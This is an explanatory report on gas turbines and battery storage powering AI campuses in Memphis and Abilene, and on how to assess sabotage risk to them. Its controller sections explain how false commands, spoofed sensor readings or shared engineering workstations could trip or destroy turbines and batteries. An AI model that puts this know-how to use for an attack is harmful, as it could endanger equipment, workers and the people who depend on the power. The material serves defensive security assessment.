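# On-site gas turbines and battery storage at AI campuses: assessing and reducing the added sabotage risk

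## How on-site power works at an AI campus and why its controls matter

An AI campus is a group of data center buildings that house the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. The largest new ones need more than a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a big power station produces. Data centers have traditionally bought their power from the public grid and kept diesel generators for emergencies. Since 2024, a growing number of AI developers have built gas-fired plants on or beside the campus, often with large batteries. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. Computers start, stop and regulate the heavy machinery, so anyone who controls those computers, with or without permission, can interrupt an AI project or break its equipment.

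### Why developers build their own plants

AI campuses build on-site power mainly because it is faster than waiting for the grid. A data center in northern Virginia can wait as long as seven years for a grid connection, according to Thomas in *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from the market intelligence firm Cleanview. He estimates that an AI data center brings in $10–12 million per megawatt per year, so a one-gigawatt campus loses $10–12 billion in sales for each year it waits. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a power plant for a campus of that size costs about $5 billion. On these figures, opening six months early brings in roughly the price of the plant. Chaaban, Hart and De Simone make the same argument in *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, written for the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova,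 which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the independent estimates also support it.

By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 such plants in the United States, with over 115 gigawatts of planned capacity. Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, according to the Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Operating capacity has still grown faster than expected. In mid-2026 Thomas counted about 2 gigawatts in operation and forecast at most 3.2 by December.

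These campuses differ in how much they depend on their on-site plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that in July the risk analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking only 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, in which on-site power is the primary supply. It also reports that power engineers worry such sites will miss their reliability targets.

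### What the machines do

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a set of blades, which spin a generator. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes the main kinds. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. It typically produces 30 to 60 megawatts and reaches full output five to ten minutes after a cold start. Industrial turbines, which are designed for stationary use, produce about 5 to 50 megawatts and take about twenty minutes to reach full output. Heavy-duty turbines produce around 400 megawatts and burn less fuel per unit of electricity when their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine. They take years to obtain and install, so developers in a hurry have mostly bought smaller machines.

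A reciprocating engine uses pistons, like a car engine, but is much larger. Common models produce between 3 and 20 megawatts and reach full output in about ten minutes. Because each engine is small relative to a campus's demand, a campus needs many of them. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a two-gigawatt system would need 500 engines of 5 megawatts each. Some developers choose fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

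Small machines make it cheap to keep spares. In one worked example from Pandey and colleagues, a data center that needs 200 megawatts has 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Twenty-three run at about 80% of their capacity, so that the other running engines can pick up the load if one stops, and three stand by to cover maintenance. This protects the campus well against the chance breakdown of a single engine, but much less against a bad command or faulty software update that reaches all 26 at once. Safety engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault or intrusion disables several supposedly independent supplies together. Each turbine or engine has a unit controller, the computer that starts, stops and regulates it, and identical machines usually have identical controllers.

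A containerised battery is a steel enclosure, about the size of a shipping container, that holds racks of cells. A battery management system monitors the cells' voltage and temperature and disconnects them if either goes outside safe limits. An inverter converts between the battery's direct current and the campus's alternating current. Batteries respond almost instantly but typically store only two to four hours of supply, so they cannot replace the gas plant. They power the campus for the minutes a spare turbine takes to start. They also provide load smoothing, charging and discharging quickly so that demand on the generators is steadier. Batteries are a large part of the plant. Holbrook and colleagues quote the chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, who said in July 2026 that battery power averages half of gas capacity across its data center clients.

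The weight of a turbine's rotor makes it resist sudden changes of speed, which steadies the frequency of the whole system. A battery has no rotor. As Chaaban and colleagues explain, its inverter imitates the effect only if engineers program it to. This difference matters for security because the battery's steadying effect depends on software settings, which someone can change.

The plant controller, also called a microgrid controller, sits above the individual machines and coordinates generators, batteries, breakers and load across the campus. Alongside it, protection relays open a breaker when they detect a dangerous electrical condition.

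### The meter and the four connection types

The meter measures electricity where the campus's wires meet the grid's. Substations, transmission lines and public power stations are in front of the meter, and the campus's own switchgear, batteries and generators are behind it. People in the industry use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably, but Holbrook and colleagues distinguish them by how the campus connects to the grid.

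| Connection type | What normally feeds the data center | What the grid can supply if the on-site plant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The public grid; on-site generation is for backup only | The full load, which it carries already |
| Grid-parallel | The on-site plant, the grid, or both | Power up to the permitted import limit |
| Export-only | The on-site plant, which may also send power out | Nothing, because the connection permits no imports |
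| Off-grid | The on-site plant alone | Nothing, because no operating connection exists |

A grid-supplied campus is the baseline for judging added risk. Grid-parallel campuses vary widely, and the import limit, which is the most power a campus can draw from the grid, determines how much an attack on the on-site plant could achieve. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 megawatts and has 1,200 megawatts of on-site generation. If every on-site generator stops, the grid can carry the whole load with a 1,000-megawatt import limit. With a 250-megawatt limit, the campus must find 750 megawatts elsewhere or shut down that much computing. An assessment that describes the campus only as "grid-connected" therefore omits the most important figure, the import limit.

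Unlike an off-grid campus, an export-only campus is still electrically part of the grid, even though it takes no net power from it. Its frequency moves with the rest of the grid's. Disturbances elsewhere on the grid can reach the campus, but the other generators also help steady it.

A campus with a grid connection can island, which means it opens a breaker, runs temporarily on its own generation, and later closes the breaker to reconnect. An off-grid campus has no grid connection and would have to build one to get outside power. This difference changes what a saboteur could misuse. A campus that can island has control functions for leaving and rejoining the grid, and a false command to either could cause trouble. An off-grid campus does not need those functions, but it has no outside supply when something else goes wrong. Its own equipment must always provide the inertia that steadies frequency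 and the surge of current that breakers use to detect a short circuit.

A campus can also move from one type to another. Many developers use their plants as "bridge power" until the utility connects the campus, then keep the generators as backup. Axios reported that the first xAI campus in Memphis began off-grid and now has a grid connection. Any description of a site's connection therefore needs to include the date it applies to.

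### Control surface, sabotage and three outcomes

Specialists call the computers in such a plant operational technology, or OT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *operational technology*, defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes building management and fire control systems, so even a grid-supplied data center has plenty of OT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats OT separately from office computing because its performance, reliability and safety requirements differ. For example, an operator who restarts the controller of a running turbine to install a security update may lose the turbine's output, while office laptops can be restarted any evening.

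A plant's control surface is every function through which someone can command its equipment or feed it false data, on site or remotely. It includes both the panel on an engine's cabinet and a manufacturer's remote connection. False data matters because controllers act on sensor readings, so a controller that is working properly will still take the wrong action if it receives a false temperature.

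Sabotage here means a deliberate act, by an outsider or someone with legitimate access, that aims to interrupt the power supply or damage the equipment. It does not include theft of data or AI models, or accidents, although accidents are useful evidence of the consequences. In July 2026 the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and the site fell back on diesel generators. Axios, which described the outage, did not suggest it was deliberate, but a saboteur who stopped the same turbines would have caused much the same disruption.

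A successful intrusion can end in at least three ways, and reports of "hacked" power equipment often run them together.

The mildest outcome is lost monitoring, where the operators can no longer see what the machines are doing, though the machines keep running. *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, notes that this can happen without affecting the physical process. Restoring monitoring may still require someone on site to restart equipment by hand. Operators who cannot see what their plant is doing may also shut it down as a precaution, which cuts the power.

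A campus loses power when generators stop, breakers open or batteries disconnect. The computers then shut down or switch to backup. If nothing is broken, staff can restore power once they have found the cause and trust the controls again.

Damaged equipment is the worst of the three because it takes so long to replace. Pandey and colleagues gave end-of-2025 lead times of 18 to 36 months for new aeroderivative turbines and 15 to 24 months for reciprocating engines. Some vendors will swap in a replacement turbine core, which shortens the wait for customers who have arranged it. Attackers can cause physical damage without sophisticated software. MITRE's *Damage to Property* (2020) describes a Polish student who used a remote control to send legitimate signals to the Łódź tram system without authorization, reportedly derailing four trams.

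A single operation can produce more than one outcome, and an assessor should ask for separate evidence of each. In the 2025 attacks on Polish infrastructure that MITRE lists under loss of view, the intruders wiped devices and also damaged remote terminal units, protection relays and operator workstations. This damage to the controls falls well short of wrecking a generator. Evidence that intruders cut off operators' view of a plant, or even ruined its control electronics, does not show that they could have destroyed a turbine.

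### Who might want to sabotage AI computing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most explicit account of a state's motive for sabotage. It argues that a government which sees a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI will try to disable the rival's project, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The paper lists attacks on chip-cooling systems or "nearby power plants" among overt cyberattacks. Its ladder of escalation includes both data centers and their power plants as targets of cyberattacks and, further up, of physical strikes.

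The paper presents this as a description of where the great powers already stand, and it regards physical strikes as probably unnecessary. But it also advises states to expand their ability to carry out such cyberattacks, including ones that undermine cooling or power, so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

The phrase "corresponding power plants" fits a campus with its own generation much better than one supplied by the grid. Many power stations feed a public grid, so disabling one would seldom cut power to a particular data center. An off-grid plant serves one customer, so stopping it does not cut power to anyone else. That could make it a more acceptable target for a government that wants to halt an AI project without hurting a city. Hendrycks and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it is consistent with their advice to build data centers in remote places so that an attack would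 spare the population.

States have since shown that they will attack data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain, disrupting power delivery among other things. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three of the Russian internet company Yandex's data centers. Those attacks were part of a series that appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. All of these attacks used explosives and took place in wartime. They establish a motive for at least some governments, but they are not evidence that anyone has sabotaged an AI campus through its power plant's controls.

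Criminals have a simpler motive, which is extortion. At the revenue Thomas estimates, an hour without power costs a one-gigawatt campus more than $1 million, so criminals could demand money by threatening an outage. It is harder to say how many people have the skill to cause one. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that only states and highly skilled operatives could mount sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, but they expected AI to enable more people to do so. An assessment made now should not assume that the number is still small.

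Generating power on site changes an attacker's opportunities but leaves the motive largely the same. A grid-supplied campus already has backup generators with their own controllers, and it depends on a utility whose control systems an attacker might also reach, so simply counting the computers in the new plant would overstate the added risk. The assessment has to establish what someone could command at this campus, who could do it, and what effect it would have, counting only what would not have been possible under grid-only supply.

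## Establishing what is installed at Memphis and Abilene and who runs it

An assessment starts with an inventory of the generators and batteries on site, their owners and operators, and the power the campus can draw from the grid. Every entry needs a date and a source, because these campuses change within weeks and published figures often conflict. SpaceXAI's data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, show how much of this inventory an outsider can compile from public documents. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

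### Colossus 1

SpaceXAI has two operating data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Their power supplies are very different, though news reports often treat them as one site. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, an inventory from May 2026, puts their combined on-site generation at about 1.5 gigawatts. About 1.3 gigawatts of that served Colossus 2, which had no utility power at the time, according to Cleanview. Colossus 1 had about 0.2 gigawatts and a grid connection.

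Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 on mobile gas generators, four months after the first ones arrived. The fleet peaked at 35 turbines. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) pointed out in a letter to Musk that the county health department's July 2025 permit covered only 15. SpaceXAI then removed temporary turbines as grid power arrived, and by May 2026 Cleanview could see 12 turbines with a combined output of about 198 megawatts.

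The site's grid supply is less certain. In May 2025 the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), reported that it was supplying 150 megawatts and that the company had asked for another 150. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that a new substation was complete, and put the site's grid supply at 300 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, also notes in *Colossus 1* that cables ran from the newest substation to the building in February 2026. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites an August report in a local newspaper that MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis campuses combined.

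These figures may describe different things. Satellite images can show that a substation exists, but not how much power the utility has agreed to send through it or how much the customer takes. An assessor should record 300 megawatts as an outside estimate of capacity and 160 megawatts as a reported ceiling on supply, then ask SpaceXAI for the service agreement, which should give the import limit.

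Counts of the site's Megapacks, Tesla's containerised batteries, also disagree. Cleanview's timeline gives 168 in May 2025, but its satellite count a year later found 119. Cleanview does not explain the drop. SpaceXAI may have moved some to Colossus 2, where Epoch AI's images show a battery facility by September 2025. The timing makes a move plausible, but only delivery and transfer records could confirm it. The 168 could also have included units that were on site but not yet in service, or the satellite analysts could have missed some.

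The power ratings differ even more than the counts. Cleanview's figures imply about 1.9 megawatts per Megapack in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026. The local chamber of commerce gave a total of 150 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. Multiplying a satellite count by an assumed rating could give a total that is wrong by a factor of two, so the inventory should take each unit's model and rating from its nameplate.

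### Colossus 2 and the plant across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports that xAI bought a former Duke Energy power station there in mid-2025 and built medium-voltage lines to carry the electricity to the data center. An inventory limited to the data center's address would miss almost all of its generation.

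The Southaven plant will probably serve several buildings. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) lists two more data centers under construction nearby and another in planning, and reports that SpaceXAI expects the plant to power future data centers in the area. The plant's equipment therefore belongs in the inventory of every building it powers.

The number of turbines at Southaven grew so fast that a count means little without a date. The most authoritative count is in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, in which the state and MZX Tech, a SpaceXAI affiliate, agreed that the company was operating 69 temporary turbines.

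| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | Court exhibit, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| January 6, 2026 | At least 27 | Court exhibit, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| April 2026 | 46 | State regulator's count, cited by Cleanview |
| May 9, 2026 | 57 | Court exhibit, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
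| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Satellite count by Cleanview |
| June 2026 | At least 60 | Court exhibit, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | Order agreed between the company and the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality |

Cleanview's satellite count in May was within two of the number in the court exhibit, which suggests that outsiders can count objects as large as turbines fairly accurately. Groups on the ground were less accurate: when the NAACP and two environmental law organisations sued in April, they believed there were 33 turbines, 13 fewer than the regulator's count.

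MZX Tech agreed to begin retiring the 69 temporary turbines on August 18, 2026, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). The state had originally let the company run the trailer-mounted machines without a permit for up to 12 months. Under the order, 13 may run longer than that, three of them for up to five extra months, according to the same article. The company told Memphis Flyer that it would remove the last of the turbines by July 2027.

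SpaceXAI is building a permanent plant of 41 turbines, with a combined output of about 1.2 gigawatts, to replace them. Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines makes 33 of the turbines and ProEnergy makes the other eight. Mississippi issued the permit in March 2026, and the state's permit board upheld it in November, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). Cleanview found none of the 41 in place in May, and after the July order SpaceXAI described the plant as under construction.

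Until the changeover ends, an inventory should list the temporary and permanent turbines separately, because their controllers and service contracts may differ. It should also identify each machine by serial number, because a count would not reveal that a crew had swapped one machine for another with a different history. The temporary turbines are on trailers and can be moved to another campus, and House Energy and Commerce Democrats asked Musk whether he planned to relocate them.

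Colossus 2 also has far more batteries than Colossus 1. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed that number or published specifications, as Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) points out. In November, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) put the capacity being installed at 5.9 gigawatt-hours, with more to come. Checking that figure against the number of Megapacks would require knowing how much energy each one stores.

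### The new grid connection

The entry for Colossus 2's grid supply changed at the end of November. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned company, generates electricity and sells it to local utilities, including MLGW. Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that SpaceXAI had asked TVA to supply Colossus 2 directly. On August 20, TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech.

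On November 29, 2026, Musk announced on X that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts, which he wrote would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the next day that the company and TVA were officially linked. When Voltgrid News covered Musk's post, TVA had not confirmed his figure, and its only documented approval was the August one. Musk's figure is up to ten times the minimum that TVA's board approved.

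Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts by June, before counting cooling. A grid supply of 100 megawatts would only supplement the turbines, while one close to a gigawatt could power most of the campus. From the end of November, an assessor should stop describing Colossus 2 as off-grid, but leave the import limit blank until TVA or SpaceXAI provides it. They should also ask whether the new supply runs in parallel with the turbines or feeds separate buildings, since only a parallel connection needs controls that synchronize the turbines with the grid.

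The older description of Colossus 2 as off-grid may need qualifying. The 160-megawatt ceiling that Voltgrid News relays covers MLGW's supply to both campuses, which suggests that Colossus 2 already had some utility service. It could have been a small supply for offices or construction, but the combined figure is not broken down by site.

### Owners, lessors and customers

SpaceXAI owns the chips in both Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, uses all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two sites, according to Cleanview, which cites SpaceX's stock-market filing. An outage would therefore interrupt the work of Anthropic, which does not own the power plant.

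MZX Tech owns the land under Colossus 2 and the Southaven plant, and will be TVA's direct customer. The agreed order also names it as the operator of the 69 temporary turbines, which makes it answerable to the regulator but does not establish whose employees start and stop the turbines.

SpaceXAI rents some of those machines. According to Cleanview, its main turbine lessor is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which has committed about 1,140 megawatts to SpaceXAI, or 67% of Solaris's order book. VoltaGrid has also supplied machines, including the first mobile generators at Colossus 1. An assessor needs to know which units are rented because a lessor may keep the right to service its equipment remotely.

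SpaceX has also been buying turbines. In its filing, it disclosed an April 30, 2026 agreement to acquire mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and purchases of additional turbines for $925 million through 2029. House Energy and Commerce Democrats wrote in July that Musk had personally spent around $1 billion on a company that owns and operates a large mobile turbine fleet. These may be separate deals, since the amounts and buyers differ.

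The letter asked SpaceXAI for a list of every turbine it owns, leases, rents or otherwise controls, with the model of each. The request came from a congressional committee that had already met the company, which suggests that this information is not public. The previous owner of a purchased turbine may also still have access to it, because that company may continue to maintain the machine and keep its remote connection. The inventory should therefore list the owner, the operator and the maintenance contractor in separate columns, even where one company is all three.

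The same questions apply to the new grid equipment. TVA said that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers for its new supply, according to the newspaper report that Voltgrid News relays. This leaves unclear who will own and operate them afterwards. If SpaceXAI does, its staff will run high-voltage equipment of a kind that utilities often look after.

### Abilene

Crusoe, a data center developer that used to mine cryptocurrency, builds and operates the Stargate campus in Abilene. Oracle leases the campus and runs the cloud service, and OpenAI is the end customer. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the first 200-megawatt phase began operating in September 2025, and the developers plan about 1.2 gigawatts in total. The campus uses a different mix of grid and on-site power than the Memphis site.

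Abilene has had a grid connection from early on. Crusoe has said that the data center connects directly to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) grid, which covers most of the state, and that it draws mainly on the region's renewable power. Crusoe has also built a 360-megawatt gas plant on site, which it finished in January 2026 after 13 months. The plant has five aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova and several industrial turbines from Solar Turbines.

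Cleanview suggests that the turbines may serve as bridge power until the full grid connection is ready. This inference fits poorly with Crusoe's statement that the site already draws mainly on ERCOT. Without the import limit and operating records, an assessor cannot tell whether the gas plant powers the campus every day or only in emergencies. If it is only backup, the campus is much closer to the grid-only baseline than one would expect from its 360 megawatts of turbines.

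Of the 29 GE Vernova turbines Crusoe has ordered, the inventory should list the five in Abilene's 360-megawatt plant as installed and the other 24 as ordered, destination unknown. Crusoe ordered ten in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025, with a combined capacity of nearly a gigawatt, and did not say where they would go. Cleanview infers that most or all of them could be for Abilene, because together with the Solar Turbines units they would add up to roughly the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts. The match is some evidence for this, but a developer that expects to rely on the grid has no obvious need for on-site generation equal to its whole load.

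Whether Abilene has batteries is also uncertain, and an assessor should record it as "not established" rather than assume the site has a large battery because Memphis does. Cleanview's equipment list for Abilene contains only turbines. Its equivalent list for Colossus in Memphis includes Megapacks, so the omission is some evidence that Cleanview found no batteries at Abilene, but it does not prove that there are none.

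A separate 900-megawatt project for Microsoft adjoins the Stargate campus. An assessor working from aerial images could easily attribute one project's equipment to the other, so each project needs its own inventory with a clear boundary.

### The scale of the trend

Few campuses yet have on-site plants as large as these. According to the company's own figures, the temporary turbines at Southaven had a combined capacity of at least 1,445 megawatts in June, before their number reached 69, compared with 4.9 gigawatts operating at all American data centers in October. A single site can therefore account for a large share of operating capacity, and the practices of a few companies may not be typical of later projects.

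Knuhtsen and colleagues expect more than 40 gigawatts of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028. That is about twice the capacity operating or under construction in the United States in October, so the forecast depends heavily on projects that developers have announced but not started. SpaceX alone aims to add about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues found 3.6 gigawatts of that under construction.

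They also observe that SpaceX builds so quickly that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight". If a company chooses its generators after construction begins, its engineers have less time to design the control network and check what each supplier has connected to it. An inventory made during planning will be wrong by the time the campus opens, so the assessor should repeat it when the plant is ready to run and again after every large delivery.

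### What outsiders cannot establish

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public information about data centers is often incomplete. Analysts can fill some of the gaps by counting turbines and battery containers in satellite images, and permits and court filings often name the manufacturer. None of these sources shows how the computers that control the equipment connect to one another.

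For a sabotage assessment, how the machines are networked matters more than the exact number of turbines. The public sources on Memphis and Abilene do not show whether each group of machines has its own control network or one plant controller commands them all. They also do not show which companies can connect from outside, whether those companies can change settings or only read data, or who can approve or cut off their access. Operators have good reason not to publish such details, because the details would help an attacker.

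An assessor therefore needs the operator's cooperation. The documents to ask for include a current network diagram, a list of accounts and their permissions, and the service contracts for every rented or recently purchased machine. Someone should then walk through the plant and compare the documents with the equipment, because drawings can easily become outdated at a site that adds 30 turbines in seven weeks, as Southaven did in spring 2026.

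Where the operator will not share these documents, the inventory entry should be marked "unknown". Assessors should not assume that a campus is open to intruders because no outsider has seen its defences, or that it is secure because the company could build a gigawatt plant in months.

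## Listing the controllers and what each one can command

After identifying the machines, the assessor can list the controllers that run them. Each entry should record what the controller commands, which measurements it relies on, the worst credible result if it fails or someone misuses it, and the separate protection that would limit the harm. The worst credible result is the worst the equipment's design allows if that protection also fails. If the protection works, the result is usually only a shutdown.

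### The turbine's controllers

A gas turbine usually arrives as a package with several controllers already fitted. Solar Turbines' *Turbomachinery Package Specification Titan 250 Generator Set* (2008) describes one such package in enough detail to serve as a checklist. It covers only one model as sold in 2008, so it cannot show what any particular campus has installed.

To start the turbine, the unit controller tests the oil pump and fuel valves, blows out leftover gas, lights the fuel and brings the machine up to speed. It then closes the breaker that connects the generator. A normal stop lets the turbine idle and cool first, while an emergency stop opens the breaker and cuts the fuel at once. After a serious fault, the controller blocks a restart until someone resets the controller. If someone sends a false stop command, the campus therefore loses that machine's output, but staff can restart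 the turbine once they trust the controls again.

Speed regulation, or governing, can fail far more destructively. The generator's electrical load holds the rotor back. If the load suddenly disappears while fuel keeps flowing, the rotor accelerates, and the governor has to cut the fuel quickly. An overspeeding turbine can throw blades through its casing and is usually a total loss, according to engineers in the Control.com forum thread *Most Important Protection for GT/ST*. They describe damage from vibration, overheating or lost lubrication as usually repairable. A forum thread is weak evidence, but manufacturers also devote most of their separate protection to overspeed.

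The unit controller relies on its sensors. On the Titan 250, it averages the readings from a ring of temperature sensors, raises an alarm if one strays from the average, and shuts the turbine down if two do. This protects the turbine from a broken sensor, but it also allows false readings to stop a healthy turbine. False readings that agree with one another are more dangerous, because neither the controller nor the operators have reason to suspect them. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, hid the true operating values from the engineers there (Fox-Penner, Tonkin et al., *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats*, 2025).

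Generator voltage control adjusts the current in the generator's rotor winding, which sets the output voltage. Solar Turbines lists three modes. One holds the voltage constant, and the other two suit a generator running alongside a large power source such as the grid. The correct mode depends on whether the campus is connected to the grid, and a controller left in the wrong mode may regulate badly. Excessive voltage could damage insulation in the generator or the equipment it feeds, and low voltage could make the computers switch to backup power.

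In the Titan 250 package, the module that regulates voltage also synchronizes the generator, shares load between units and acts as a protection relay. If compromised, this one module could cause a dangerous voltage and fail to react to it, so the assessor should check whether the switchgear has a separate protection relay.

Vibration and temperature monitors track the condition of the bearings, shaft, gearbox and generator windings. They can raise alarms and trigger a shutdown. If a monitor fails silently, the turbine keeps running and a worn bearing may go unnoticed until it does expensive damage. In some packages the unit controller can configure the vibration monitor. Such a monitor protects well against wear, but less well against someone who has taken over the unit controller.

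The last layer is the trip system, which stops the turbine when normal control has failed. *Overspeed Protection System Design, Verification and Testing* (2014), by a GE engineer in Turbomachinery Magazine, says that the primary controller should prevent overspeed in ordinary operation, and that an emergency system must be able to detect overspeed and act without the controller's help. On older turbines the emergency system is a mechanical bolt on the shaft, while newer turbines use electronics.

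The Titan 250 has a separate overspeed detector and a backup shutdown system. When the backup detects that the main processor has failed, it opens the generator breaker, closes the fuel valves and keeps oil flowing to the bearings. It may not activate if the processor is running normally on wrong instructions, so the separate overspeed detector matters more against sabotage.

Reciprocating engines need the same entries for fuel, speed, voltage, monitoring and trips. The assessor should take the details from the engine maker's documents, because they will differ somewhat from a turbine's.

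### When protection is independent

Protection is independent of a controller if it still works after the controller fails or is misused. The backup protection described in GE's *Tripping Reliability*, part of the manual for its Mark VIe turbine controls, is a good benchmark. It has its own power supplies, processors, and input and output circuits. Its hardware and software also differ from the primary system's, so a single design flaw is unlikely to defeat both. The backup performs only a few functions, typically emergency overspeed protection, a manual trip and a check that the generator is in step before its breaker closes.

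Redundant protection is not necessarily independent. Many trip systems have three channels and stop the turbine when two of them detect a problem. Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* describes one such system, which keeps working if one channel fails. But if someone loads the same wrong limit into all three channels, the two-out-of-three vote will not catch the error.

The trip system, which should stop the turbine when something goes wrong, is not independent of the unit controller if both can be reached from the same engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers write control programs and change limits. Malware on that workstation could send the turbine a harmful command and also weaken the trip system. A shared network creates the same risk if someone who has reached the controller can change the trip system's settings from there. Putting the two systems on separate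 processors in separate cabinets does not remove either risk.

Manufacturers use the word "independent" more narrowly. Emerson calls its overspeed system completely independent of the governor, and the system's speed modules can stop the turbine without the governor. But the governor's controller communicates with those modules to configure their trip limits and run tests. The assessor needs to know whether anyone can change the trip limit through that connection while the turbine is running, and what would prevent it.

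The answer can vary between sites that use the same product. For example, Woodward, another manufacturer, sells an overspeed device that can exchange signals with the plant's controls over dedicated wires or through data ports. Emerson offers speed control, overspeed protection, vibration monitoring, generator voltage control and a safety system on one platform. A single platform is easier to maintain, but the assessor should check closely which tools and accounts its parts share.

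Control and protection may also share a power supply. Losing that supply can cause severe damage, as it did at Callide C, a coal-fired power station in Queensland, Australia. Unit C4 lost both its alternating-current supply and its direct-current backup. According to CS Energy's *Unit C4 incident technical findings and learnings* (2024), the turbine tripped and steam stopped driving it, but the unit could not disconnect from the grid. The generator then drew power from the grid and kept spinning as a motor. Its oil pumps had no power, and the machine was wrecked.

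Callide is a steam plant and its failure was accidental, but gas turbines also need control power, breakers and lubricating oil. The accident is a counterexample to the forum's view that lubrication damage can usually be repaired. According to its *Callide Unit C4 recovery*, CS Energy has since improved the station's generator protection and direct-current supplies. An assessor should trace what each trip system needs to complete a shutdown, including power for the breaker and the oil pump.

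The GE engineer writing in Turbomachinery Magazine attributes most overspeed protection failures to slow controllers or to inadequate maintenance and testing. The date and result of the last trip test therefore belong in the assessment along with the wiring diagram.

### The battery's controllers

*Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering for Protecting BESS* (Stewart, Wright and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) examines grid battery energy storage systems (BESS) part by part and gives the most detailed public account of what each battery controller can do.

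The battery management system sets the cells' safe limits from measurements of voltage, current and temperature, and the inverter relies on those limits. If the limits are wrong, cells can enter thermal runaway, in which a cell produces heat faster than it loses it and may set its neighbours on fire. Fox-Penner and colleagues, from the consultancy Brattle and the security firm Dragos, describe the battery management system as the deepest point in a battery that anyone can reach remotely. Fuses and fire protection limit the damage if they work independently of the battery management system.

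In an accident in Australia, one action disabled several of these protections. On July 30, 2021, a fire destroyed two Tesla Megapacks while engineers were commissioning the Victorian Big Battery. Energy Safe Victoria's *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021) gives a coolant leak as the most likely cause. The leak short-circuited electronics in one Megapack, and the resulting fire spread to the next.

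Staff had correctly used a key switch to take the first Megapack offline after 13 hours in service. The switch also turned off the unit's monitoring, cooling and battery protection, including the controller that could have blown a fuse to isolate the faulty part. The control room would not have received full data in any case, because a new Megapack took 24 hours to connect to the monitoring system.

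The finding relies heavily on tests by Tesla, the equipment's manufacturer, although the regulator also examined the scene and the data. Tesla and the site's operators have since fixed the specific problems. The fuse controller now stays on when the key switch is off, monitoring connects within an hour, and a new alarm automatically takes a faulty module out of service. Other battery designs may have similar dependencies, so the assessor should ask which protections stay active in every operating mode, including maintenance.

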